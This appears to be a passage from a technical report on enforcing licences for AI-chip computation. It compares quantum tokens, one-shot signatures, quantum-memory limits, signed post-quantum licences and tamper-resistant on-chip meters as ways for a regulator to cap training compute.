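Each token signs one bit, so a longer message needs more tokens. An attacker can use the published programs to search for a member of $A$ or $A^\perp$, which takes about $2^{n/4}$ steps with a quantum search. Making the search take $2^{128}$ steps requires 512 qubits per signed bit. Choosing one chip out of 20,000 takes 15 bits, or 7,680 qubits, and signing a 256-bit digest of an arbitrary message takes 131,072 qubits. By comparison, Wiesner's token needs 309 qubits.

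### Hiding a secret inside a public program

Researchers replaced the broken polynomials with obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can turn every program into a black box, so cryptographers turned to a weaker property called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which one was obfuscated.

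This is enough to hide some secrets. Suppose one program contains a secret key and another does exactly the same job without it. If the obfuscated version of the first program revealed the key, anyone could tell it apart from the obfuscated version of the second.

Mark Zhandry used indistinguishability obfuscation in 2019 to make hidden-subspace money secure without black boxes. Andrea Coladangelo and colleagues did the same for signing tokens in *Hidden Cosets and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2021). They shift $A$ and $A^\perp$ by secret random strings, so that 0000 is no longer special, and publish obfuscated programs that recognise the shifted sets.

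The obfuscation has to withstand quantum computers. The best-founded construction, which Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published in 2020, relies partly on elliptic curves, so Shor's algorithm would break it. The alternatives rely on newer lattice assumptions that cryptographers have tested much less than those behind ML-DSA. After the attack on HAWK, this lack of testing is a considerable drawback.

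### Keys that the developer makes

The issuer of a signing token knows $A$, so it can sign any number of messages, and it has to deliver the quantum state to the developer. With a one-shot signature, the developer makes its own public key and quantum signing key, and even the developer can't produce valid signatures on two different messages. Fabrizio Genovese and Lev Stambler point out in *A Note on Publicly Verifiable Quantum Money with Low Quantum Computational Resources* (2025) that the weaker signing tokens are still useful when an issuer wants to create many of them. A licensing authority does want that, so for licences the main attraction of one-shot signatures is that nobody has to deliver a quantum state.

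Someone first has to set up the scheme by publishing a few programs that everyone uses. One of them takes a string $x$ and returns a pair $(y, u)$. The value $y$ selects one of a huge number of secret sets, each a shifted subspace, and $u$ is a member of that set. Another program does the reverse. The developer then makes a key in four steps:

1. Put a row of qubits into an equal superposition of all possible strings $x$.
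2. Run the first program on the superposition, so that each $x$ has its own $y$ and $u$ beside it.
3. Run the reverse program to erase $x$.
4. Measure $y$.

The measurement gives a random $y$, which becomes the public key. The remaining qubits are in an equal superposition of all members of the set that $y$ selects, and they form the signing key. Repeating the procedure almost certainly gives a different $y$, so the developer can't make a second signing key for the same public key.

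A signature on the bit 0 is any member of the set that starts with 0, and a signature on 1 is any member that starts with 1. Suppose that $y$ happens to select the set $A$ from the earlier example, and that the developer wants to sign 1. It measures the first qubit. Half the time the result is 1, which leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|1010\rangle + |1101\rangle\big),$$

and measuring the other qubits gives 1010 or 1101, either of which will do. The other half of the time the result is 0, which leaves

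$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0000\rangle + |0111\rangle\big).$$

The developer can still move this state to the other half of the set. It applies the Hadamard operation to every qubit, which gives a superposition of eight strings, four of them in $A^\perp$. It then uses a third published program, which recognises those four, to reverse the sign of the other four. Applying the Hadamard operation to every qubit again gives the required superposition of 1010 and 1101.

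To check the signature, a chip runs the reverse program on $y$ and the string to confirm that the string belongs to the right set, then reads the first bit.

The example is far too small to be secure. After measuring all the qubits and getting 1010, the developer could repeat the same steps and obtain a signature for 0 half the time. With $K$ strings in the set, the chance falls to $2/K$, and a full-sized scheme could have $K = 2^{384}$.

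### From a flawed proof to working circuits

Ryan Amos, Marios Georgiou, Aggelos Kiayias and Zhandry proposed one-shot signatures in 2020, with a proof that their construction was secure if its programs were black boxes. A fatal error in the proof was discovered in 2023, although nobody had found an attack. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) argue in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* that the original method could not be repaired. Two signatures under one public key amount to a collision, which is a pair of inputs for which a function gives the same output. The 2020 method probably cannot show that collisions are hard to find, even for a completely random function.

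Shmueli and Zhandry therefore built the new scheme described above. In their proof, they remove the published programs one at a time and show at each stage that an attacker who could find collisions before could still find them afterwards. This leaves a random function that sends exactly two inputs to each output, and earlier researchers had proved that a quantum computer can't find collisions in such a function quickly.

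Shmueli and Zhandry then replaced the black boxes with obfuscated programs. The scheme scrambles its inputs with a secret permutation, and nobody had known how to obfuscate a permutation with any guarantee of security. They designed one whose outputs can be rearranged inside the obfuscated program without detection. This gave the first one-shot signature with a proof based on widely studied assumptions, namely indistinguishability obfuscation, one-way functions and learning with errors (the kind of lattice problem behind ML-DSA).

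Two more constructions soon followed. In October 2025, Andrew Huang and Vinod Vaikuntanathan published *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025), which handles longer messages. A month later, Shmueli and Zhandry published *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025), in which the number of qubits in a key grows only in proportion to the security parameter $\lambda$, although the proof assumes black boxes. In September 2026, *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026) listed these three papers as the only known constructions. It also describes how to build one-shot signatures that can be verified with an existing signature scheme's procedure, provided that scheme meets a certain security condition, so a chip might be able to use a signature checker it already has.

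*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, published in June 2026 by Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues at the quantum companies BTQ Technologies and QPerfect, gives the first detailed circuits for these signatures. The table shows the paper's figures for signing one bit. A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit made from many physical ones, and a gate is one elementary operation. The last column applies when the first measurement gives the wrong bit, which happens half the time.

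| $\lambda$ | Qubits in the signing key | Logical qubits in total | Gates to make a key | Gates to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 206 | 226,000 | 311,000 |
| 5 | 55 | 479 | 8.1 million | 10.5 million |
| 8 | 136 | 1,256 | 196 million | 214 million |
| 10 | 210 | 2,438 | 678 million | 761 million |

The signing key has $n = 2\lambda^2 + \lambda$ qubits, or 32,896 for $\lambda = 128$. Extending the paper's formulas for the rest of the circuit to $\lambda = 128$ gives a total of at least 556,000 logical qubits.

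Such a large $\lambda$ may be unnecessary. The proof's guarantee depends on $\lambda$, but the number of steps the known attacks need depends on the length of the public key, $r = 2\lambda(\lambda-1)$ bits. A developer who wanted to cheat could keep making keys until two had the same public key, which takes about $2^{r/2}$ attempts. With $\lambda = 12$ that is $2^{132}$ attempts, and the signing key has only 300 qubits. A quantum algorithm could find such a match in about $2^{r/3}$ steps, but it would need an enormous memory. Guarding against it takes $\lambda = 15$ and 465 qubits. In either case, signing a 256-bit digest adds 256 qubits to the key. Cryptographers also choose key sizes for ordinary signatures based on the best known attack, so a few hundred qubits is a reasonable figure to compare with Wiesner's 309.

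Making the keys would still be slow. At one gate per microsecond, the 678 million gates needed for each key would take about 11 minutes, so one quantum computer would need 157 days to make 20,000 keys.

### What the circuits leave out

These counts don't include the obfuscation needed to hide a secret cipher key in the published programs. Anyone who extracts that key can rebuild the signing key for any public key and sign as often as they like. In one early line of work, the size of an obfuscated program grew as the 10.92th power of the original's size, and later as the fifth power. Even the fifth power would turn a program of a million gates into one of $10^{30}$. In special cases, recent methods produce obfuscated programs whose size grows only slightly faster than the original's. Muraleedharan and colleagues think this might eventually be tolerable for the part that hides the cipher key,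 but they still consider it too large for their implementation. The developer would also have to run the obfuscated programs on a quantum computer, which makes any increase in size harder to handle.

To save qubits, Muraleedharan and colleagues also omitted the secret permutation. Scrambling an equal superposition of all strings leaves it unchanged, so an honest developer gets the same key without it. A dishonest one, however, can start the circuit from a different state. Muraleedharan and colleagues found two ways to exploit this:

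- Someone who knows a public key $y$ can prepare the input so that the circuit returns $y$ again, together with a second copy of its signing key.
- Someone can run the circuit twice on inputs that are entangled with each other. The two runs then give the same random $y$ and two copies of its signing key.

Either attack would ruin a licensing system, because the developer makes the keys and is also the party likely to cheat. Obfuscating the whole circuit doesn't help, since the attacker only needs to choose its input. Muraleedharan and colleagues suggest adding an operation at the start that leaves the honest input unchanged and disrupts others, but they haven't chosen one or proved that it would work. The approach would also require obfuscating a quantum circuit, which is much less developed than obfuscating an ordinary program.

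They did add a check that blocks a third attack, on the signing step. Their faster way to sign long messages shifts the state from the measured message to the intended one. Without the check, a developer could feed a finished signature back in and shift it to a different message.

The one-shot schemes with a security proof do not yet have a practical circuit, and a dishonest developer can defeat the schemes that do have circuits. The table is therefore best read as a lower bound on the resources a secure version would need.

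### Assigning a licence at the moment of use

Suppose that engineers solve these problems. Nobody seems to have proposed one-shot signatures for licensing computation, but Muraleedharan and colleagues describe a delegation protocol that supplies most of what is needed. In it, one party authorises another to sign a single message. A licence could work like this:

1. The developer makes a one-shot key pair and sends the public key $y$ to the issuer.
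2. The issuer signs a certificate stating that the holder of key $y$ may assign one chip-day before 31 March. It uses an ordinary post-quantum signature.
3. The developer stores the certificate and the quantum signing key.
4. When the developer decides where to use the licence, it signs the message "chip 4471 may run for one day" with the one-shot key.
5. Chip 4471 checks the certificate, the one-shot signature and its own number, and then runs.

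Only the developer needs a quantum computer, and all the messages are ordinary data. The chip doesn't store the secret table that was the main weakness of checking Wiesner tokens on the chip. The setup still creates one secret, the cipher key inside the published programs. The issuer could run the setup itself, since it is the party that double use would harm, but it would then have another key to protect from theft.

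The developer can't also assign the licence to chip 4472, because that would require a second signature under $y$. The signature is an ordinary string, though, so the developer can copy it freely. Other chips reject the copies because the signed message names chip 4471. Chip 4471 must record that it has used the licence, or it would accept the same string again.

The chip could use a stored counter for this, as in Petrie's first design. It could also adapt the challenge-response version by requiring the developer to sign a message containing a fresh random number from the chip. Unlike in Petrie's version, where only the issuer can answer the chip, the developer can answer on its own, using permission it obtained weeks earlier.

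Of the schemes considered so far, only the one-shot licence lets the developer choose the chip at the last moment with no call to the issuer and no redemption list. Chip-bound licences fix the chip in advance, and vouchers require a call to the issuer.

This benefit depends on how often the developer can reach the issuer. Suppose the issuer grants chip-bound licences for the whole 58-day run in advance, and ten of the 20,000 chips fail permanently each day. Each failed chip leaves an average of 29 days' licences unused, so the developer loses about 17,000 chip-days, or 1.4% of the run. If the issuer grants licences every morning instead, each failure wastes less than a day's licence and the loss is negligible. The benefit is greatest for a data centre that stays off the internet for security, or for a country that doesn't want a foreign regulator's servers to be able to halt its chips. An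 issuer who wants to be able to halt them would see the same feature as a disadvantage and set early expiry dates.

### Fewer keys, refunds and resale

The developer could use one key for many chips. Sattath's *Quantum Prudent Contracts with Applications to Bitcoin* (2022) lets each signing token have its own value, and a licence could too. The issuer could certify one key for 20,000 chip-days, and the developer could use it to sign a single digest of a list that names every chip and its random number. Each chip would need only its own entry and 15 short hashes to confirm that it was on the list. The run would then take 58 keys instead of 1.16 million. Those keys would take about 32,000 qubits in total with $\lambda = 12$, and under two million with $\lambda = 128$. However, the developer would have to assign each day's licences all at once.

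One-shot keys also make refunds possible. A developer with an unused licence can sign the message "I return this licence". This uses up the key, so the issuer can safely grant a replacement. With Petrie's licences, by contrast, the issuer has to trust the developer's account of how much allowance a power failure destroyed. If a one-shot key's qubits decay in storage, however, the developer can't sign anything and has no way to prove its loss.

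Shmueli and Zhandry describe how Alice can pay Bob by classical message: Bob makes a new one-shot key, and Alice uses hers to sign Bob's public key. Bob then holds the issuer's certificate, Alice's signature and his own unused signing key, and he can pay someone else in the same way. Developers could trade compute licences like this without telling the issuer. A regulator who wants to know who is training large models would probably forbid such trades by having chips reject any licence that has been signed over to another key.

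### A box with a counter

An ordinary secure device could do almost all of this today. Banks keep signing keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that use a key without revealing it. The issuer could put a certified signing key and a counter set to 1.16 million into such a box and install it at the data centre. Whenever the developer named a chip, the box would sign a licence for it and lower the counter by one. It would stop signing when the counter reached zero. The developer could choose chips at the last moment, without contacting the issuer, and the chips would check ordinary signatures. The box could also report how many licences it had left to sign.

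The box is secure only if the developer can't open it. A developer who extracted the key or wound back the counter could license every chip without limit. By Petrie's test of whether an attack scales, the box is therefore a more attractive target than any single chip. A one-shot key doesn't have this weakness, because its security doesn't depend on keeping anything secret from its holder.

But the system relies on tamper-resistant AI chips anyway, and a developer who can defeat their protections needs no licences of either kind. One-shot keys help against a developer who can open one well-protected box but can't tamper with thousands of chips. Such an attacker is plausible, perhaps a government laboratory with a few months to work on the box, but the issuer has cheaper defences. It could require signatures from two boxes by different manufacturers, replace the keys every week, send inspectors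 to look for damage, or collect signed usage reports from the chips and compare the total with what it granted.

One-shot signatures could also fail at every site at once. If someone extracted the cipher key from the obfuscated programs, every developer with a copy of that key could sign as often as it liked, whereas opening one box exposes only that box's key.

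## Storing and delivering quantum tokens

Measuring a quantum token turns it into ordinary data that anyone can copy. Wiesner's tokens, those of Molina and colleagues and one-shot signing keys must therefore stay unmeasured until the developer uses them. (S-money needs no such storage.)

To hold an issuer's tokens, a data centre would need a link that brings in the photons, a memory that stores each photon's state and releases it on demand, and equipment to measure the released state or send it on. The combined losses and errors must also stay low enough that a verifier can tell a degraded original from a copy. A developer who makes one-shot keys needs the memory but not the link.

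### Hours for a spin, seconds for a photon

Physicists describe a quantum memory by its coherence time, efficiency and fidelity. Coherence time is how long a stored qubit keeps the relation between its $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ parts that distinguishes $|+\rangle$ from $|-\rangle$. Efficiency is the fraction of photons that the memory returns. Fidelity measures how close a returned state is to the original. For Wiesner's states, it is the chance that a returned qubit passes the issuer's test.

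The longest coherence times come from europium ions in a crystal a few degrees above absolute zero. *Practical quantum tokens* (Kukharchyk, Boche and colleagues, 2026) gives a record of 18 hours for the ions' nuclear spins. *Long-lived quantum memories with rare-earth ions doped in crystals* (Sa, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the record as six hours, although it cites a 2025 paper with a figure of more than ten hours in its title. Neither the six-hour nor the 18-hour experiment stored any light.

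Storing a photon in such a crystal takes four steps:

1. The crystal absorbs the photon, which leaves a single excitation shared among a huge number of ions.
2. A laser pulse moves the excitation into the ions' nuclear spins, where it lasts much longer.
3. Radio pulses flip the spins at intervals, so that the drift after each flip cancels the drift before it.
4. More laser pulses reverse the transfer, and the crystal emits the photon.

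Magnetic noise causes most of the drift. If the field changes slightly from $B_0$ to $B_0 + \Delta B$, the frequency of a spin becomes roughly

$$\omega(B_0) + S_1\,\Delta B + \tfrac12 S_2\,(\Delta B)^2.$$

At about 1.3 tesla, in one particular direction, $S_1$ is zero for one pair of spin states, so small fluctuations hardly matter.

In 2021 researchers used this field to store light for an hour, but they stored bright pulses, which would be useless as tokens. A bright pulse contains many photons in the same state, so a cheat could measure some of them in each basis and learn the state. A token needs pulses of about one photon, and these are much harder to store. The field weakens the crystal's absorption, so most photons pass through. Adding more europium would help the crystal absorb them but would shorten the coherence time. The radio pulses are also slightly imperfect and leave some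 ions in the wrong state, which then emit stray photons. This noise is weak compared with a bright pulse but not compared with a single photon.

Kukharchyk and colleagues report that single photons have been stored for up to 1.3 seconds, with an efficiency of 12.5%. Sa and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same line of work, report that after one second the signal was only 1.3 times the noise, which they consider too weak to preserve a qubit.

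Lv, Zhu and colleagues did much better in *Minute-Scale Photonic Quantum Memory* (2025) with a method that uses all of the crystal's natural absorption. They stored qubits for 5.6 seconds with 88% fidelity, and the efficiency took 27.6 seconds to fall to 1/e (37%) of its starting value. Sa and colleagues still listed this as the record a year later.

| Memory | What it kept | For how long | Limitation |
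|---|---|---|---|
| Europium crystal | coherence of nuclear spins | 6 to 18 hours | stored no light |
| Europium crystal | bright pulses | about 1 hour | many photons in each pulse |
| Europium crystal | pulses of about one photon | 27.6 seconds | 8.2% efficiency at 5.6 seconds |
| Cold atomic gas | half of an entangled pair | 0.46 seconds | 58% efficiency at the start |
| Diamond, nuclear spin | coherence of one spin | 18 seconds | a separate spin for each qubit |
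| Diamond, electron spin | coherence of one spin | 20 milliseconds | needs temperatures near absolute zero |

Kukharchyk and colleagues call the storage times of the diamond memories "too short for a realistic quantum money scheme". They suggest that these memories could still serve an autonomous device, such as a satellite, that has to sign a few commands between contacts with the ground.

Lv and colleagues also detected a signal after 42 seconds, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.27 for a single photon. By their formula, this corresponds to a fidelity of about 69%. That is above the 67% limit for measuring the photon and preparing a new one, so the memory still counts as a quantum device. But it is too low for even the six-state tokens of Pastawski and colleagues, which need a fidelity above 83%.

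### Losses let a cheat share out one token

After 5.6 seconds of storage, the memory built by Lv and colleagues returned 8.2% of the photons, or about 25 from a 309-qubit token. A verifier that accepted tokens from this memory would have to accept 25 correct qubits as enough. A cheat could then split the original photons among 12 chips, 25 to each, and get 12 licences from one token. The no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent this, because the cheat copies nothing. The cheat doesn't need a better memory either, since they could send the photons straight from the fibre to the chips.

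This attack works whenever a verifier tolerates losses of half or more. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* describes the version for tokens that the holder measures. The holder answers the first verifier's questions about one half of the qubits and declares the other half lost, then swaps the halves for the second verifier. Researchers noticed how seriously losses weaken security only after publishing the first demonstrations.

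Losses below half make the attack harder but still reduce the error rate the scheme can tolerate, because a cheat can share out some photons and make imperfect copies of others. Longer tokens can make up for error rates below that limit, but not for the loss of more than half the photons.

Other memories already have much higher efficiencies. Sa and colleagues cite a crystal memory that exceeded 80% by placing the crystal between mirrors, so that light passes through it many times. *90%-Efficient Optical Storage in a Rare-Earth Crystal with a Low-Loss Impedance-Matched Cavity* (2026) reports a higher figure. Sa and colleagues leave combining such mirrors with the method of Lv and colleagues to future work.

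Errors must fall as well as losses. If the mirrors removed all losses but left the error rate at 12%, and the verifier allowed 14%, each token would need about 13,500 qubits by the formula of Pastawski and colleagues, or 270 million qubits for one morning's licences.

### Bringing the token to the data centre

Optical fibre loses photons too. At the best wavelengths for fibre, the fraction that survives a distance $L$ is about $e^{-L/20\text{ km}}$, so half are lost after 14 km. If the photons come from a memory that returns 77% of them, the combined loss reaches half in less than 9 km.

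The developer can get round this limit if the memory can signal that it has caught a photon without revealing the photon's state. The developer then tells the issuer at delivery which qubits are missing, and the issuer deletes them from its table. The developer gains nothing by falsely reporting a qubit as lost, because the issuer will no longer check it. The bound of 3/4 on copying still holds for each remaining qubit, as long as each pulse contained only one photon. Losses on the way out of the memory remain a problem, because the developer discovers them only when using the token.

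With this kind of reporting, distance mainly slows delivery. Over 100 km, about one photon in 150 arrives, so filling the memory with 6.2 million qubits would require sending about 920 million photons, which would take a quarter of an hour at a million photons per second.

Teleportation achieves something similar. The issuer and the data centre first share entangled pairs of qubits, repeating failed attempts until they have enough. The issuer then measures each token qubit together with its own half of a pair and sends the data centre two ordinary bits, which the data centre uses to put the other half into the token qubit's original state. A lost photon therefore destroys only a spare pair. *Enhanced security in Quantum Token protocols using Hybrid Spin-Photon Interfaces* (2026) proposes issuing tokens this way through defects in diamond.

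The photons must also suit both the fibre and the memory. The memory of Lv and colleagues works with yellow light at 580 nanometres, which ordinary fibre carries poorly, so the data centre would have to convert each photon's wavelength. Another option is to create photons in pairs, with one at a wavelength that suits the fibre and the other at one that suits the crystal. *Long-lived telecom-heralded single-photon storage in an absorptive spin-rephased quantum memory* (2026) describes the first reported experiment with such pairs to store true single photons while using radio pulses to protect the spins. With bright pulses, the same memory lasted about three milliseconds.

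The issuer could also load a quantum memory at its office and send it by van. Sa and colleagues regard transportable memories as a serious goal, but an hour's journey would require storage for more than a hundred times as long as the current record for single photons. Hanouz and colleagues note that even existing test networks for quantum communication do not yet include memories.

### Quantum money in the laboratory

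The first experiments on quantum money did not store the quantum states. *Experimental investigation of practical unforgeable quantum money* (2017) calls its demonstration "on-the-fly" because the equipment generated the states and read them out immediately. *Experimental preparation and verification of quantum money* (2017) also used no memory, and describes storage as "a daunting challenge". Later experimenters chose uses in which the customer does not need to wait, such as authorising an online payment (2023) and signing a contract (2024).

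Mamann, Nieddu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum cryptography integrating an optical quantum memory*, were the first to add a real memory, a cloud of caesium atoms cooled with lasers to about 20 millionths of a degree above absolute zero. The source encoded 28 random states in the polarisation of weak light pulses. The cloud held each pulse for one microsecond, then released it to a detector. The memory returned 77% of the light, and 0.7% to 1.8% of the results were wrong, depending on pulse strength.

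Weak pulses bring a further risk because a laser can't deliver exactly one photon on demand. When the average is one photon, 26% of the pulses contain two or more, and the security analysis assumes that a cheat can copy those pulses perfectly. At that average, the error rate was 0.78%, about 20 standard deviations below the permitted maximum, which implies a maximum of roughly 2%. Pastawski and colleagues could allow an error rate of almost 17% because they assumed single photons and didn't have to account for such heavy losses.

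The experiment shows that a memory can meet the strict requirements on loss and noise, but it falls well short of storing a usable banknote. The atoms held one state at a time, with a new one arriving every 35 microseconds, so the memory never held all 28 states together. The same 28 states were also sent 4,000 times to collect enough data. A real issuer couldn't do that, because the holder could measure different copies in different bases. Mamann and colleagues calculate that the scheme would stay secure for up to six microseconds of storage, about as long as light takes to travel 1.2 km through fibre, and they consider much longer times possible with cold atoms.

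*Quantum Secure Authentication with Color Centers in Diamond*, by Strocka, Belhassen and colleagues (2025), reports a detailed simulation, although *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* counts it as a second experiment with real storage. In the design, each photon reflects off a tiny diamond cavity containing a single defect, and detecting the reflected photon confirms that the defect's spin now holds the qubit. The user later transfers the state to a new photon and sends it back to the issuer over half a kilometre of fibre.

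The simulated scheme almost never works with current components. Coupling the light into the cavity succeeds 98% of the time, converting its wavelength 73% and detecting it 98%. Each happens twice, so the total efficiency is

$$(0.98 \times 0.73 \times 0.98)^2 \approx 0.49.$$

The shortest token in the study has 42 qubits, and the verifier requires at least 41 of them. At 49% efficiency, at least 41 photons would survive in about five of every trillion attempts. Strocka and colleagues find that the efficiency must exceed 90% for the issuer to accept even about one token per second. With storage in a nuclear spin, the acceptance rate starts to fall after about ten milliseconds.

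A different design uses diamonds that the bank prepares and hands over in person, so it needs no fibre link. Each token is a small group of qubits, all in the same state. A thief can learn something about the state by measuring the group, but the group contains too few qubits to reveal it accurately. *Security Analysis of Ensemble-Based Quantum Token Protocol Under Advanced Attacks* (2024) tested forgeries on an IBM quantum processor, using coins of up to 10,000 tokens with 30 qubits each. Kukharchyk and colleagues report that, in related tests, a bank would accept a forged coin with a probability below $10^{-22}$ and its own coin more than 99.9% of the time. These tests used the processor in place of a diamond, and they didn't show that anyone could store such a coin.

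### Six million qubits every morning

At 309 qubits per licence, the developer in the running example needs 6.18 million qubits a day. Kukharchyk and colleagues list at most 1,650 separate light signals for one crystal memory. At one qubit per signal, a day's licences would fill about 3,750 such memories. The diamond design would need a separate cavity for every qubit. These figures assume perfect equipment. If the verifier allowed 5% errors, the tokens would have to be longer, and the daily total would rise to 11.9 million qubits.

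Cost may not be the main obstacle. Kukharchyk and colleagues think the necessary cooling and magnets are too expensive for private users but affordable for large institutions. A company with 20,000 AI chips is such an institution.

The storage time is harder to achieve. Stored tokens are useful mainly during an outage, when the developer can't reach the issuer, so they have to outlast it. A memory that lasts half a minute would help only with interruptions too short to affect chips with day-long licences. To cover a week-long outage, the data centre would need to hold 43 million qubits for up to seven days.

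Lv and colleagues' quantum memory falls far short of this. In their fitted curve, efficiency after time $t$ is proportional to $e^{-(t/27.6\text{ s})^2}$. Fewer than one photon in a thousand would come back after one minute, and about one in two billion after two minutes. They expect a more uniform magnet to extend storage to several minutes.

The issuer could reduce the number of qubits by letting each token cover more computation:

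| One token covers | Tokens needed | Qubits needed | Computation at stake in one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| one chip for a day | 20,000 a day | 6.18 million a day | 1 chip-day |
| 100 chips for a day | 200 a day | 61,800 a day | 100 chip-days |
| the whole site for a day | 1 a day | 309 a day | 20,000 chip-days, or 1.7% of the run |
| the whole site for a week | 1 a week | 309 a week | 140,000 chip-days, or 12% of the run |

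If the whole site used one token per day, a memory that holds 1,650 signals could store five days' licences. This would solve the capacity problem, but the qubits would still have to last as long as before.

Larger licences also give the issuer less control. A developer who used a site-wide token twice would gain 20,000 chip-days at once, and a thief would need to take only 309 qubits. If the token decayed, every chip would stop. With weekly tokens, an issuer who wanted to halt the run might have to wait seven days for the current token to expire.

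A Wiesner token can't carry a message, so it can't specify which chips it covers. A single verifier would have to check the site-wide token and then send a signed permission to each of the 20,000 chips. That verifier would need as much protection as the tamper-resistant signing box that could replace one-shot keys. A one-shot key can sign a list of chips, but it requires a quantum computer.

Such a computer could also solve the storage problem. It could in principle keep a qubit for as long as it runs by repeatedly detecting and correcting errors. A common rule of thumb is that each well-protected qubit requires a thousand physical ones. A site-wide token would then need about 309,000 physical qubits, and a day of single-chip tokens would need more than six billion.

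### What it costs to keep a signed file

Even with the bulkier SLH-DSA signatures, chip-bound licences for the whole 58-day run take up 9.1 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. They can stay there for years without cooling.

Signed licences are also quick to check. An ordinary processor core verifies an ML-DSA signature in well under a millisecond, so one core could check a morning's licences in less than 20 seconds, though in practice each chip checks only its own. Verifying a quantum token requires single-photon detectors or a quantum link back to the issuer, and every photon lost on the way makes the token less likely to pass.

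Kukharchyk and colleagues suggest combining quantum tokens with post-quantum cryptography, so that breaking one layer would not compromise the whole system. A chip could require both a token and a signed licence. A forger would then have to defeat both, provided the chip checked the token itself instead of relying on a signed message that someone else had checked it. But an honest developer's chips would stop whenever either the token or the licence failed, and the token would fail far more often.

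The developer can also back up signed files, and restore the licences from another disk if one breaks. The no-cloning theorem rules out backups of a quantum token, so a cooling failure could destroy every licence in the building. The issuer could replace the lost tokens, but it would first have to cancel their serial numbers with every verifier in case the developer still had the tokens. Verifiers would then need an up-to-date list of cancelled tokens, although avoiding a shared list was the main reason for using quantum tokens.

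## Counting the computation and stopping an unlicensed chip

Even if engineers solve the storage problem, a genuine quantum token shows only that the issuer granted a chip-day. It doesn't count the chip's work or stop the chip when the day ends.

O'Gara and colleagues say that any licensing mechanism needs licences, meters, and throttling actions, which slow or halt a chip that has no valid licence. Quantum tokens could improve only the licences. The chance of duplicating a 309-qubit token is at most $2^{-128}$. But if the meters on the 20,000 chips run 1% slow, the developer gains about 11,700 chip-days over the 58-day run while redeeming only genuine tokens.

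### What the meter counts

Petrie's first design counts clock cycles, which are easy to track and roughly proportional to the number of operations in training. Converting cycles to operations depends on how much the chip does in each cycle. At two billion cycles a second, a chip in the running example performs 500,000 FLOP per cycle. But Nvidia's H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and California's law counts integer and floating-point operations alike, whatever their precision. If the issuer had based the cycle allowance on 16-bit training, a developer who trained in 8 bits could perform up to $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations with licences for $10^{26}$.

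A chip could instead count its operations directly, or measure the data it moves to memory or exchanges with other chips, or the energy it uses. O'Gara and colleagues note that modern AI chips already track many of these quantities. Measuring several at once makes tampering harder, because a chip that reported little arithmetic while drawing full power would stand out.

An auditor can't tell from a count what the work was for, and a chip also uses up its allowance when it runs a finished model for customers. The statutes require the count to be tied to one model. To help with this, the chip could sign its meter readings with a private key that never leaves it, a method O'Gara and colleagues suggest for accounting for compute. The signed report could also include the licence number and a short fingerprint of the model before and after the day's work. An auditor could then link the reports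 into a chain, so that the developer couldn't pass off one long run as several short ones.

The developer might withhold some of the reports. Licences help the issuer detect this, because it knows how many chip-days it granted and how many reports to expect. A chip-bound licence is more useful here than a bearer licence, because the issuer can also identify which chip's report is missing.

### Three designs

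Ansari compares three ways to build a meter into an AI chip.

The first is Petrie's newer design, in which each of the chip's thousands of security blocks keeps its own allowance and lowers it as the chip works. An attacker has to defeat many blocks, but Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defences. Makers of smart cards and payment terminals have found that protecting a circuit against someone who measures or disturbs it takes a lot of space.

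In the second design, a separate "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything else, and a sealed enclosure surrounds both. Petrie and other researchers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor monitors all instructions and data that go in or out, so it can avoid counting the same work twice and enforce more complicated rules than a simple allowance. If sensors detect an intrusion, the processor erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. The design lets engineers concentrate their defences on one boundary, which is also the only one an attacker has to break. All the chip's traffic has to pass through the processor, and Ansari found no published work on how much this would slow the chip down.

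The enclosure must also let out hundreds of watts of heat without creating a way in, and it makes repairs harder. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms matter in a large cluster. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a site with 20,000 chips would have five or six a day, and more than 300 during the run. If each alarm destroyed the chip, the developer would lose about 1.6% of its chips to false alarms.

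The third design adapts counters that chips already have. An H100 can count floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. The manufacturer would have to add a limit set by the licence. This is the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined cheat, because firmware can access the counters and engineers designed them to debug programs.

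| Design | Cost | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small blocks | less than 1% of an H100's area for 10,000 blocks | needs research; no working prototype | blocks lie exposed, with little room for defences |
| One guarded processor | an extra processor and enclosure; unknown loss of speed | needs research; strong physical protection could take several years | a single point of failure |
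| Existing counters | lowest, since the counters are already on the chip | counters exist, but a tamper-resistant version does not | firmware can reach the counters |

Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules in the near term, where companies are cooperative, and guarded processors for international agreements.

A token made of photons would fit the first design badly, because ten thousand blocks can't each have a photon detector, though they can each check the same signed file. One detector would have to check the token and send the blocks a signed message. An attacker who defeated that detector would defeat every block, so the design would lose its main strength, redundancy. One-shot signatures avoid this problem because they are ordinary strings, which every block could check.

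None of these meters has to be perfect. Ansari argues that for companies and criminal groups, cheating only has to cost more than complying. Physical attacks by a government's laboratory wouldn't scale to thousands of chips, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. Ansari is more worried about a government interfering with the supply chain, because a flaw hidden in the design or introduced at the factory would reach every chip in a production run. The flaw would work equally well whether the licences were signed files or quantum states.

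### Who enforces a bearer licence

A developer can use bearer licences on any chip, so if 200 chips fail, their licences work just as well on the replacements. But something still has to stop the computation when nobody presents a licence. That could be the chip itself, the data centre's operator, or an inspector with the power to shut the data centre down.

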